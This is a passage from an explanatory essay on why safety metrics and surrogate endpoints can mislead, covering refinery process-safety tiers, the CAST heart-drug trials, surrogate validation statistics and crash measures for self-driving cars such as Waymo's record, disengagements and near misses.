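In 2007 the Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a shared set of process safety metrics. The union withdrew in 2009 because it thought industry had too many votes on the committee. API continued the work and published Recommended Practice 754 in 2010.

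The document arranges metrics in four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 are lagging metrics that count process safety events with defined consequences, such as releases above a set size. Companies that adopt the practice must publish these counts as rates per hour worked. Tiers 3 and 4 cover earlier signs of trouble and are not standardised, so they can't be used to compare sites.

Publishing release rates is an improvement, because Texas City's managers would have found them harder to overlook than an internal count. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2012 *Recommendations Status Change Summary* raises the serious objection that most sites will probably have too few Tier 1 and 2 events for the counts to be effective indicators. It adds that the document entirely fails to address their statistical validity.

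Suppose a safe refinery averages two such events a year and a refinery twice as dangerous averages four. If the events occur at random, the more dangerous refinery will still have two or fewer in about 24% of years. The rate also depends on hours worked. If a construction project doubles the total hours worked at a refinery, its rate will halve even if it has just as many releases.

The 2012 assessment also criticized the tiers because they could leave out potentially important events, such as releases that stay below the threshold because a control system worked. Any threshold involves a compromise. A high threshold leaves too few events to count, or ignores a small leak like the one at Davis-Besse. A low threshold adds many events that may have little to do with disasters, and whose number may depend more on how willing staff are to report them.

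The U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepted the document's third edition as an adequate response and closed the matter (*Recommendation Status Change Summary*, 2022). Among other changes, that edition required weighting events by severity. The decision does not revisit statistical validity, and neither assessment cites evidence that a site's results in any tier predict major accidents. The tiers measure the right kind of hazard, which is a good reason to prefer them to injury rates, but showing that they predict major accidents requires separate evidence.

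### Studying only the plants that failed

Investigators studied Texas City and Davis-Besse because something had gone badly wrong there. These cases show that indicators can look good at a very dangerous site, but not that this is common. Even a useful indicator will often look good before a disaster if it looks good at most plants.

For example, suppose 900 refineries have low injury rates and a 1% chance of a disaster over some period, while 100 have high injury rates and a 5% chance. We would expect nine disasters in the larger group and five in the smaller one. Investigators would find low injury rates in nine of the fourteen cases, even though a disaster is five times as likely at a refinery with a high rate.

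Claims about warning signs have the same problem. Hopkins cites research showing that virtually every major accident had warning signs, and that the organisation could have prevented the accident by responding to them. But investigators who search a plant's records after an accident already know which signs mattered. They can't tell whether those signs were unusual unless they search equally hard at plants that had no accident.

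The Baker Panel examined all five of BP's American refineries and found serious process safety deficiencies, including overdue inspections, at every one, though only Texas City had suffered such a disaster. Texas City had many more losses of containment, with 607 in 2004, compared with 99 in 2005 at Toledo, the highest of the other four. But Texas City was also the largest and most complex refinery, and these counts aren't adjusted for size. Cracked nozzles were also a poor guide to which reactor would develop a hole in its lid, as Davis-Besse did, because all six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks too.

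Case studies can still settle some questions. One explosion at a refinery with an excellent injury record refutes the idea that such a record guarantees process safety, and internal documents can show which figures executives trusted. But finding out how often plants with good figures are seriously dangerous would require inspecting a random sample of them, most of which will never have a disaster.

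## Why is a correlation with harm not enough?

A metric can correlate with harm and still mislead the people who act on it, because an action that improves the metric may leave the harm unchanged or make it worse. Refinery explosions are too rare for a company to test this directly, but medical researchers have tested it many times. They randomly assign patients to a treatment or a placebo, then compare the two groups on deaths and on a *surrogate endpoint*, which is a measurement used in place of death or illness, such as blood pressure in place of strokes.

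### The heartbeat drugs

Some heart attack survivors develop ventricular premature beats, which are extra beats that start too early in the heart's main pumping chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that abnormal rhythms in these chambers were associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of cardiac death, particularly sudden death. Many sudden deaths come from a failure of the heart's rhythm, so doctors had good reason to hope that suppressing the extra beats would save lives.

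Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) effectively suppressed abnormal heart rhythms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe rhythm problems, and eventually more than 200,000 Americans a year took them. Nobody had yet tested whether the drugs reduced deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) did so in heart-attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour but few or no symptoms. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first tried the drugs on each recruit and recorded the heartbeat to see whether the drugs reduced the premature beats. Of 2,309 recruits, 1,727 (75%) responded, and the investigators randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. A failure to improve the proxy therefore could not explain a bad result.

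The investigators stopped using encainide and flecainide early because too many patients were dying:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
| Deaths in the final count, 1991 | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

In the final figures, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients over an average of ten months. Trials stopped early because of harm tend to overestimate it, but the preliminary report's 95% confidence interval put the death rate on the drugs at 1.6 to 4.5 times the rate on placebo, so chance is unlikely to explain the extra deaths. Milder events would have given no warning, because fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about as common on placebo as on the drugs.

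*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports a second trial, in which the investigators continued testing moricizine in patients more likely to have serious rhythm problems. They stopped this trial early too, because moricizine increased cardiac deaths in the first two weeks and was unlikely to show a long-term benefit. The first trial could not have measured such an early effect because all its recruits took a drug during the selection phase.

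The result applies to a narrow group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, notes that all of their heart attacks had occurred between six days and two years earlier, and argues that doctors were wrong to extend the warning to other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence.

### How a good predictor can fail

Fleming and DeMets describe four ways in which a surrogate can correlate with an outcome but give the wrong answer about a treatment:

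- The surrogate may be a by-product of the disease. A scarred heart might produce both extra beats and sudden death, in which case suppressing the beats would leave the scar. This is the pattern that Manheim and Garrabrant call causal Goodhart.
- The disease may kill in several ways, and the treatment may block only the one that involves the surrogate.
- The treatment may work without affecting the surrogate. In children with a rare immune disorder, interferon gamma cut serious infections by 70% but had no detectable effect on the two laboratory measures that researchers had originally planned to rely on. A trial of those measures alone would have rejected a good drug.
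- The treatment may have effects that have nothing to do with the disease.

They consider unintended effects the most plausible explanation in most cases. Their evidence includes 50 trials of older cholesterol-lowering treatments, in which cholesterol fell by 10% on average and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, so total deaths rose by 1%. In another trial, sodium fluoride increased the density of older women's spinal bones by 35% but apparently made their bones brittle. Women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among those on placebo.

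Fleming and DeMets could only speculate about which explanation was right for the heartbeat drugs. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing a surrogate, because the researchers would have had to anticipate a mechanism that they still didn't understand after seeing the deaths.

### More deaths from a better marker

A small example shows how this can happen even if the correlation is real. Among 1,000 untreated patients, 300 have some marker of disease. Of these, 10% die, compared with 2% of the rest. A drug reduces the number with the marker to 100 but raises everyone's risk of death by 3 percentage points.

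| | Untreated patients | Risk | Deaths | Treated patients | Risk | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the marker | 300 | 10% | 30 | 100 | 13% | 13 |
| Without the marker | 700 | 2% | 14 | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 44 | 1,000 | | 58 |

A doctor who knew only the untreated risks would expect the drug to cut deaths from 44 to 28 (10% of 100 plus 2% of 900), but deaths rise to 58. The marker predicts death in both groups and the drug makes the marker much rarer, yet the drug kills more people than it saves. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. A larger study of untreated patients would estimate the 10% and the 2% more precisely but would not reveal the problem.

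In this example, the marker causes deaths. Removing it from 200 patients prevents 16 deaths (8% of 200), but the drug's added risk causes 30 (3% of 1,000). The drug would save lives overall only if it added less than 1.6 percentage points of risk. If the marker were only a sign of damage that the drug doesn't affect, removing it would save nobody, and 74 patients would die.

Even a drug with no side effects can produce the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that knowing the marker causes harm on average does not rule out the paradox. One reason is that an average can hide differences between patients. A drug might remove the marker from 200 people in whom the marker is harmless and produce it in 50 in whom it is deadly. The marker would then become rarer while deaths increased.

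*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox. Among both treated and untreated patients, those with better marker readings must tend to do better. The treatment must improve the readings across their whole range. Finally, among patients with the same reading, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. The drug in the example meets the first two conditions but not the third, because its patients have a higher risk of death both with the marker (13% against 10%) and without it (5% against 2%). Researchers can check the third condition directly only by counting deaths among treated patients, which a surrogate is meant to make unnecessary.

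### Prentice's criteria

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), a few months before the first CAST results appeared. Under his definition, a measurement is a surrogate if a test of whether the treatments affect it is also a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome.

Researchers usually check this with four criteria. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) writes them in terms of the treatment *Z*, the surrogate *S* and the true outcome *T*. *f*(*T* | *S*) means the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given value of the surrogate.

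1. *f*(*S* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*S*): the treatment affects the surrogate.
2. *f*(*T* | *Z*) ≠ *f*(*T*): the treatment affects the true outcome.
3. *f*(*T* | *S*) ≠ *f*(*T*): the surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. *f*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *f*(*T* | *S*): for patients with the same value of the surrogate, the treatment makes no difference to the outcome.

Prentice's own paper gives the last two criteria, as conditions on death rates over time. The third requires the surrogate to correlate with the outcome, and almost any sensible candidate meets it. The fourth is much more demanding because the surrogate has to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome, including the effect of its side effects. The drug in the worked example meets the first three criteria but fails the fourth.

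To meet the second criterion, researchers must already have shown that the treatment changes the true outcome, and by then they no longer need a surrogate for that treatment.

Researchers can't prove the fourth criterion either. They look for a remaining effect of the treatment after adjusting for the surrogate, but failing to find one doesn't mean none exists. With 200 patients in each group, a trial of the drug in the example would miss the extra 3 points of risk about seven times in ten. A surrogate may therefore pass because the trial was too small to detect the remaining effect.

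A later proposal was to estimate the share of the treatment's effect that goes through the surrogate. This share is 1 minus the ratio of the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate to the total effect. It is hard to interpret because it can exceed 100% or fall below zero. Buyse and colleagues applied the method to two trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, using the time until the cancer progressed as a surrogate for survival. The estimated share was 134%, with a 95% interval from 73% to 195%. For the drug in the worked example, the total effect is 1.4 percentage points and the remaining effect is 3, so the share is −114%.

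Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking records might show whether an education programme will prevent lung cancer, but they would be useless for judging a pill meant to prevent it in people who keep smoking.

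Defining the surrogate can also be difficult. Prentice considered using diagnoses of advanced breast cancer to judge screening programmes before enough women had died to compare them. The definition of "advanced" would have to meet two conflicting requirements. It would have to be broad enough that women outside it had almost no risk of dying, but narrow enough that women inside it had the same risk whether or not they had attended screening.

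He was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea. A large American trial of heart-disease prevention had lowered blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without producing the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that the full benefit might take many years to appear, and might never make up for the earlier risk.

### Comparing effects across many trials

Buyse and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail test with a prediction. If a treatment improves the surrogate by a certain amount, how much should it improve the outcome? To answer this, they use many randomised trials that measured both. For patient *j* in trial *i*, their model is:

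*S*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ₛᵢ + *α*ᵢ*Z*ᵢⱼ + error

*T*ᵢⱼ = *μ*ₜᵢ + *β*ᵢ*Z*ᵢⱼ + error

The two *μ* terms are the average results in trial *i* without the treatment. The treatment's effect on the surrogate is *α*ᵢ, and its effect on the true outcome is *β*ᵢ. Researchers can then plot each trial as one point and measure how well *α* predicts *β* using the trial-level *R*², the share of the variation in *β* that *α* accounts for. This is still a correlation, but it is between treatment effects rather than patient characteristics, so harmful side effects show up as trials in which the surrogate improves and the outcome does not.

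The two kinds of correlation can be very different. In the ovarian cancer trials, patients whose cancer took longer to progress tended to live longer, with a correlation of 0.94 after adjusting for treatment. That correlation alone could not show whether a drug that delayed progression would extend life by a predictable amount. Only four trials were available, so Buyse and colleagues had to treat each hospital in the two largest as a separate experiment to get enough data points.

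HIV research has a simple example of a poor surrogate. People with lower counts of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are more likely to develop AIDS. Fleming and DeMets summarise 16 major trials of early HIV drugs. The CD4 count improved in seven of the eight trials in which the treatment slowed the progression to AIDS or death, but also in six of the eight in which it did not. Knowing that a drug had raised the count therefore raised the chance that it worked from 50% (8 of 16) to 54% (7 of 13).

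### Surrogates that held up

Research on kidney disease has produced a much better result. The disease's worst consequences, dialysis and transplants, may come only after 10 to 20 years, so waiting for them is impractical in a trial of patients with early disease. Researchers can instead measure how quickly the kidneys' filtering rate declines. *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression* (Odler and Fu, 2024) discusses a meta-analysis that checked this surrogate in 66 trials with 186,312 participants.

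*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial-level *R*² of 0.97 for the three-year decline in kidney function, with a 95% interval from 0.82 to 1.00. Slowing the decline by 0.75 units a year predicted a 23% lower rate of the clinical outcome. Treatments that did not affect the decline had, on average, little or no effect on the outcome, as expected if they had no important side effects on the kidneys.

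The surrogate was partly predicting later values of itself, because the clinical outcome included very low filtering rates and large rises in creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to estimate the filtering rate. A stricter outcome, limited to dialysis, transplants and very low filtering rates, gave an *R*² of 0.92, but the interval ran from 0.56 to 0.99. Leaving out the immediate change after treatment began reduced the original *R*² from 0.97 to 0.55, so the result depends heavily on the starting point. A drug could also protect the kidneys but damage the heart. Several members of Taylor's team report funding from drug companies, though the American and European regulators have also accepted the surrogate.

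Cholesterol has also worked as a surrogate for some drugs. In a large Scandinavian trial, the statin simvastatin reduced cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Taylor and colleagues consider LDL cholesterol a valid surrogate for statins, but a weaker one for fibrates, an older class of drugs. Fleming and DeMets accept blood pressure as a reliable guide to the effects of low-dose diuretics, which had reduced strokes and heart attacks in trials, but warn against trusting it for a new type of drug.

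Surrogates save valuable time, because when a treatment works, patients who could have benefited may die or lose their kidneys while a longer trial continues. The harm from waiting should be weighed against the harm from approving treatments that don't work. A validated surrogate reduces the harm from ineffective treatments without causing as much harm from delay.

### How many surrogates have passed?

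Regulators accept many surrogates without this kind of evidence. The FDA has published a list of acceptable surrogate endpoints since 2018, and *Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) counts more than 100 combinations of disease and patient group on it. Joshua Wallach's team examined 37 listed markers for chronic diseases other than cancer in *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024). For 22 of them (59%), the team found no meta-analysis of trials comparing effects on the marker with effects on patients' health.

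For the other 15 markers, the team found 54 meta-analyses covering 109 pairings of a marker with an outcome. Only 59 pairings came with a correlation or an *R*², and only ten of those had at least one result the team classed as strong (a correlation of at least 0.85 or an *R*² of at least 0.72). When a marker has no meta-analysis, readers can't tell from the published evidence whether it is a good marker or one like the CD4 count. The gap doesn't show that the marker is bad, since some diseases may have too few trials to combine.

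The American system allows for some of this uncertainty. *Premarket Pivotal Trial End Points and Postmarketing Requirements for FDA Breakthrough Therapies* explains that accelerated approval requires only that a surrogate be "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit", and that companies must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. Traditional approval is supposed to rely on surrogates known to predict clinical benefit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope*, FDA officials have said that showing this usually requires at least meta-analyses of clinical trials.

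A British review found a similar gap in cancer medicine. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* looked at 18 appraisals by NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund. The appraisals discussed 37 surrogates. They cited randomised trials in support of 11 and observational studies in support of seven. They relied on clinical opinion for 12 and gave no evidence for the other seven.

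Even the standard for a strong association is fairly lenient. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls the cut-offs for association strength arbitrary. With an *R*² of 0.72, the typical error in predicting a treatment's effect is still about 53% of what it would be without the surrogate (√0.28 ≈ 0.53).

### Who is at risk, and what will help

Even after the CAST results, doctors can still use premature beats to decide which heart-attack survivors to monitor most closely, because for that they need to know only that patients with more of these beats die more often. But to choose a drug, they need to know how each one changes the risk of death, and they can't infer that from the correlation.

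Safety managers use metrics both to predict where harm is likely and to judge whether an intervention has reduced it. The weak link between injuries and deaths in mines can help a regulator choose which mines to inspect. But it does not show that a mine owner who cuts injuries with gloves and lifting equipment has made deaths less likely, because that is a claim about the effect of an intervention. Another mine might achieve the same reduction, and the same injury rate, by keeping people away from moving vehicles, which probably would prevent deaths.

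Prentice's point that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments therefore also applies to safety programmes. A metric that has predicted the benefits of better equipment may poorly predict the benefits of a training course. The programme may also have side effects that the metric doesn't measure. A campaign to reduce injuries that takes a refinery's maintenance crew off the pipework could raise everyone's risk of dying in an explosion, much as the drug in the example added 3 percentage points to every patient's risk.

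## Which measurements predict crashes of self-driving cars?

The best available guide to a self-driving car's future crashes is its record of less serious crashes while driving with nobody at the wheel. Even the largest such record doesn't yet show how often the car will kill someone. Companies can measure takeovers by safety drivers, near misses and test coverage earlier, but the evidence that these predict crashes is weaker. Some of them predict crashes by human drivers, but software fails differently. Very few companies have driven far enough without a human to produce a useful crash record, whereas kidney researchers could check their surrogate measure against 66 trials.

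### Miles without a death

A company whose cars have driven a long way without killing anyone can calculate the highest death rate that fits this record. If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, and the miles are independent, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)^*n*. To rule out a rate of *F* with 95% confidence, the company needs enough miles for a car that dangerous to have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

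(1 − *F*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3 / *F*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F* when *F* is tiny. The company therefore needs about three times the distance in which human drivers would cause one death.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this formula for RAND. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives a requirement of 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Stronger claims need far more driving:

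| What the company wants to show | Miles, for deaths | Miles, for reported injuries | Miles, for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate equals the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

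The requirement in the second row is so high because estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, so the company would have to wait for about 96 deaths. Meeting the requirement in the third row gives the company an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". This is right for a car slightly better than human drivers, but a much better car needs fewer miles to prove that it is safer. A car with a death rate 80% below the human rate has a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. If the company decided in advance to tolerate up to two deaths, it would need about 578 million miles, but the same car would pass about 87% of the time. That is still far too many miles for a company that hasn't deployed yet, but a large taxi fleet could drive them in a few years.

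The formula also assumes that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes Lorenzo Strigini stating this assumption explicitly. The assumption fails if a company changes its software every few months, unless the company has good reason to think that each new version is at least as safe as the last. It also fails if the company starts operating in a city with snow.

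### What the driverless record shows about deaths

On 24 September 2026, Waymo announced results covering 271.3 million driverless miles. This is close to RAND's 275 million, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

Waymo's tables don't count deaths separately, but combine them with incapacitating injuries in a category called "serious injury or worse". In an edition covering miles up to March 2026, Waymo said it didn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes and planned to add fatal crashes later. It has already published the human fatal-crash rate it intends to compare itself with. This is good practice, because choosing the comparison before seeing the result makes it harder to pick a flattering one.

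Even with no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the highest plausible rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above RAND's benchmark. With one fatal crash, it would be about 1.75. RAND's benchmark is only a rough standard for taxis in five cities, because it covers motorways, rural roads and motorcycles, and counts deaths instead of fatal crashes.

The evidence on serious crashes is much stronger. Waymo's cars had about three, compared with about 58 expected of human drivers. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Comparing the March and June editions suggests that none of the three happened in the latest 51 million miles, in which human drivers would have had about eight. If Waymo's cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of a quarter with no serious crashes would be about 1 in 3,000. The company can therefore check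 a few months of driving for a large rise in serious crashes, although some police reports may arrive late.

Comparing Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers requires several adjustments, including one for unreported crashes. Companies like Waymo must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, but 60% of human drivers' damage-only crashes and 32% of their injury crashes are never reported to the police, according to a federal estimate that Waymo cites. Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for this. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes, which probably makes that comparison less favorable to its cars.

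Another mistake is to compare a fleet's count of crashed vehicles with the police count of crashes. American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Using 1.9 would make an ordinary fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it was.

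Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day, although human crash rates are higher late at night. The results exclude motorways, and the five cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a similar concern, because the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. These limitations restrict where the result applies, but they don't make the reduction in serious crashes likely to be an illusion.

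Waymo's record supports its process for deciding when to deploy, but it can't show which measurements in that process were useful. Waymo passed its own tests and then had few crashes, and its record alone doesn't show whether a company that failed those tests would have had more.

### Do injury crashes predict serious ones?

Until self-driving cars have driven enough miles to measure deaths, forecasts have to rely on more common types of crash. Waymo's figures for five cities allow a small test of those forecasts. The figures below for human drivers are crashed vehicles per million miles, weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives. The counts of serious Waymo crashes are calculated from its published rates.

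| City | Human: any injury | Human: airbag | Human: serious | Waymo: any injury | Waymo: number of serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.23 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.32 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 2.77 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.93 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 2 |

For human drivers, the five cities rank in the same order by injury rate as by serious-crash rate. The airbag-crash rate is a worse guide. It ranks San Francisco third, although the city's serious-crash rate is by far the highest. This is probably because hitting a pedestrian or cyclist often doesn't set off an airbag, and San Francisco has many of both. A company that judged its safety only by airbag crashes could miss a danger to people outside the car.

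The Waymo columns show no such order. Los Angeles has the highest injury rate but no serious crashes. However, if the three serious crashes were distributed at random in proportion to injury crashes, Los Angeles would have none of them about a third of the time. Three crashes are far too few to tell whether the relationship that holds for human drivers also holds for Waymo.

The relationship between injury crashes and serious crashes may be different for Waymo's cars, because they have a different mix of crashes. They had 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected of human drivers. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, only 48% fewer than the 169 expected. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human total. If these crashes are usually milder, an injury crash involving a Waymo car is less likely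 to be serious than one involving only human drivers, which would fit the low share of serious crashes in Waymo's record.

Counting every reported contact would be even less useful. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour. A fleet that halved these minor crashes would lower its total substantially while preventing few injuries.

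### Disengagements

A *disengagement* is a switch from automated driving back to manual control. California's 2014 testing rules required companies to report their test miles and disengagements every year. The rules covered disengagements that happened when the technology failed or when the safety driver had to take control immediately to keep the car safe. People could easily rank companies by dividing miles by disengagements, and the public had little else to compare at the time.

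A company's rank by disengagements depends heavily on when it tells its drivers to take over. Suppose two companies each test for 10,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and they do so 50 times, preventing one crash. The second tells its drivers to wait, and they take over five times, preventing two crashes. The first company has ten times as many disengagements, but its car would have crashed half as often without the drivers.

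A company can improve its takeover figure by testing on quiet, familiar roads, where its engineers will learn less. It can also classify more takeovers as precautionary so that they don't count. The most dangerous way to improve the figure would be to discourage drivers from taking over, because that would raise the risk to people on the road.

In April 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the yearly takeover count with reports on system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become stuck in the road. These reports describe particular events better than the count does, but evidence that they predict crashes is still needed.

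Disengagements are more useful when investigated individually. As Kalra and Paddock note, engineers can work out what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened, and whether it would have crashed. This gives an estimate of the car's failures instead of a count of drivers' decisions. The estimate depends on simulating how everyone else would have behaved, such as whether a pedestrian would have seen the car and jumped back. That behavior is hardest to simulate accurately in the situations that matter most.

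Koopman would sort disengagements by cause. If the cause is a known software bug, engineers can fix it. If the cause is something missing from the company's description of the world, such as a new type of scooter, the disengagement is one of the surprises he wants companies to track. If these surprises keep occurring at a steady rate in testing, they will probably occur at about the same rate after deployment.

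The formula for miles without a death also works for surprises. A company that goes 3,000 hours without one can say with 95% confidence that they occur less than once in 1,000 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars could still meet one every hour. The result also depends on staff looking for surprises, because a team that ignores odd but harmless behaviour will record very few. Even an accurate rate doesn't show how many surprises will end in a crash, which depends on whether the car recognises that something is wrong and responds safely.

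### Removing the safety driver

A good crash record with a safety driver could reflect good software or a good driver. The number of crashes per mile is the number of dangerous mistakes the software makes per mile, multiplied by the share that the driver fails to correct.

If a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver corrects 99% of them, it will crash about once in a million miles. Suppose engineers then improve the software so that it makes such a mistake only every 100,000 miles. The driver has less to do, pays less attention and now corrects only 90%. The supervised car still crashes about once in a million miles, even though it has become ten times safer without the driver.

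Overestimating the software's safety is the more dangerous error. Replacing an average safety driver with an excellent one can improve the crash record without any change to the software, and the improvement will disappear when the driver leaves. A company therefore needs to know how many mistakes its drivers corrected as well as how many crashes occurred. It can add the crashes its drivers prevented to the actual crashes, but counting prevented crashes brings back the problem of simulating what would have happened if the drivers had not intervened.

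Some crashes also have little to do with the driver. A safety driver could probably do nothing to stop another vehicle from hitting a stationary test car from behind. A crash record from supervised testing may therefore predict crashes of this kind quite well but provide almost no information about the mistakes that safety drivers are there to correct.

Early supervised tests also covered too few miles to compare the cars' rates of injury and death with those of human drivers. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in automated mode from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. Kalra and Paddock report that researchers who compared this record with human driving could draw no conclusion about either rate. Supervised testing is still worth doing because it finds faults while a person is ready to intervene, but a small number of crashes in testing is weak evidence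 of how the car will perform without a supervisor.

### Near misses and hard braking

Near misses provide more data than crashes, and nobody has to be hurt to collect it. The best-known measure is *time to collision*, which is the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. If a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 20 metres behind another travelling at 10, the time to collision is four seconds. A related measure, *post-encroachment time*, is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, such as when a car crosses a pedestrian's path just behind her.

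Time to collision can miss dangerous situations. If one car follows another five metres behind, both at 30 metres per second, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite. But if the front car brakes, the driver behind will have almost no time to react. Hard braking is easier to record than time to collision because a simple accelerometer can detect it, but the same reading could come from a careless driver or from an alert one avoiding a child.

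Two studies suggest that near crashes and abrupt manoeuvres help to predict human drivers' crashes. *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Feng Guo and colleagues, 2010) analysed 69 crashes and 761 near crashes from a study that had fitted cameras and sensors to about 100 cars. Near crashes were more frequent in the same conditions as crashes, but estimates that used them tended to understate how much a given factor raised the risk of a crash. *Do Elevated Gravitational-Force Events While Driving Predict Crashes and Near Crashes?* (Bruce Simons-Morton and colleagues, 2012) followed 42 newly licensed teenagers in Virginia for 18 months. Those who braked hard or turned sharply more often also had more crashes and near crashes, with a correlation of 0.60, and these manoeuvres in one month predicted a crash or near crash in the next.

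The second result is weaker than it looks because the researchers counted near crashes as part of the outcome. A near crash is by definition an event that requires a sudden evasive manoeuvre, which often involves hard braking. Some of the correlation therefore arises because the same braking is counted in both the predictor and the outcome.

More importantly, as with traffic violations, a pattern that holds for careless drivers may not hold for software. A self-driving car may brake hard because it has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, which could cause a rear-end crash but doesn't necessarily make the car more likely to hit a pedestrian. Engineers can also change how hard the car brakes by editing a setting, without improving its ability to detect obstacles.

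These measures may also miss the most dangerous failures. If a car's perception system doesn't detect a cyclist, the car won't brake for the cyclist or calculate a time to collision. Its log could therefore show no near misses even if it had narrowly missed ten cyclists. Independent cameras or reports from the public might reveal them.

In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, written for the British government, Perren, Reed and colleagues (2022) recommended collecting data on near misses and traffic violations as well as crashes, because near misses and violations are more common and would show changes sooner. But they wrote that the correlation between such leading indicators and risk was "yet to be established" and could not be known before deployment. They wanted data collection to start early so that regulators could revise the indicators once crashes had accumulated.

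They also proposed gathering the same data from human drivers in comparable conditions. Any claim that a self-driving car has fewer near misses than people do requires this data, because the rate on quiet suburban streets is a poor guide to the rate in a city centre. The comparison would not by itself show that the same number of near misses means the same number of crashes for both.

Waymo's downloadable data cover crashes and miles but not near misses, so outside researchers can't use them to test whether near misses predict injury crashes. A company with records of both could check whether cities or software versions with more near misses later had more injury crashes. Waymo has about 183 injury crashes on record, which may be enough to detect a strong relationship, though probably not a weak one.

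In 2021 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of companies developing self-driving technology, recommended tracking crashes, traffic violations, abrupt movements, whether the car keeps a safe distance around itself, and how quickly it responds to objects and events. The list is sensible for comparing companies because an outsider can apply it without knowing how each car works, and most of the items have an obvious physical connection to crashes. For example, a car that regularly drives too close to others has less room to recover from a mistake.

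Koopman accepts near misses and traffic violations as warnings, but he objects to relying on good driving alone, because backup systems can hide faults. For example, if a car has three kinds of sensor and one is wrong, the car may rely on the other two and drive normally. If that sensor fails often, or if two of them tend to fail on the same object, the company's estimate of the risk is wrong even though the car has never done anything unusual. He would therefore measure those hidden failures too. They reveal weaknesses that driving measures miss, though driving measures are still useful because they can reveal errors by components that are working as their engineers intended.

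### Test coverage

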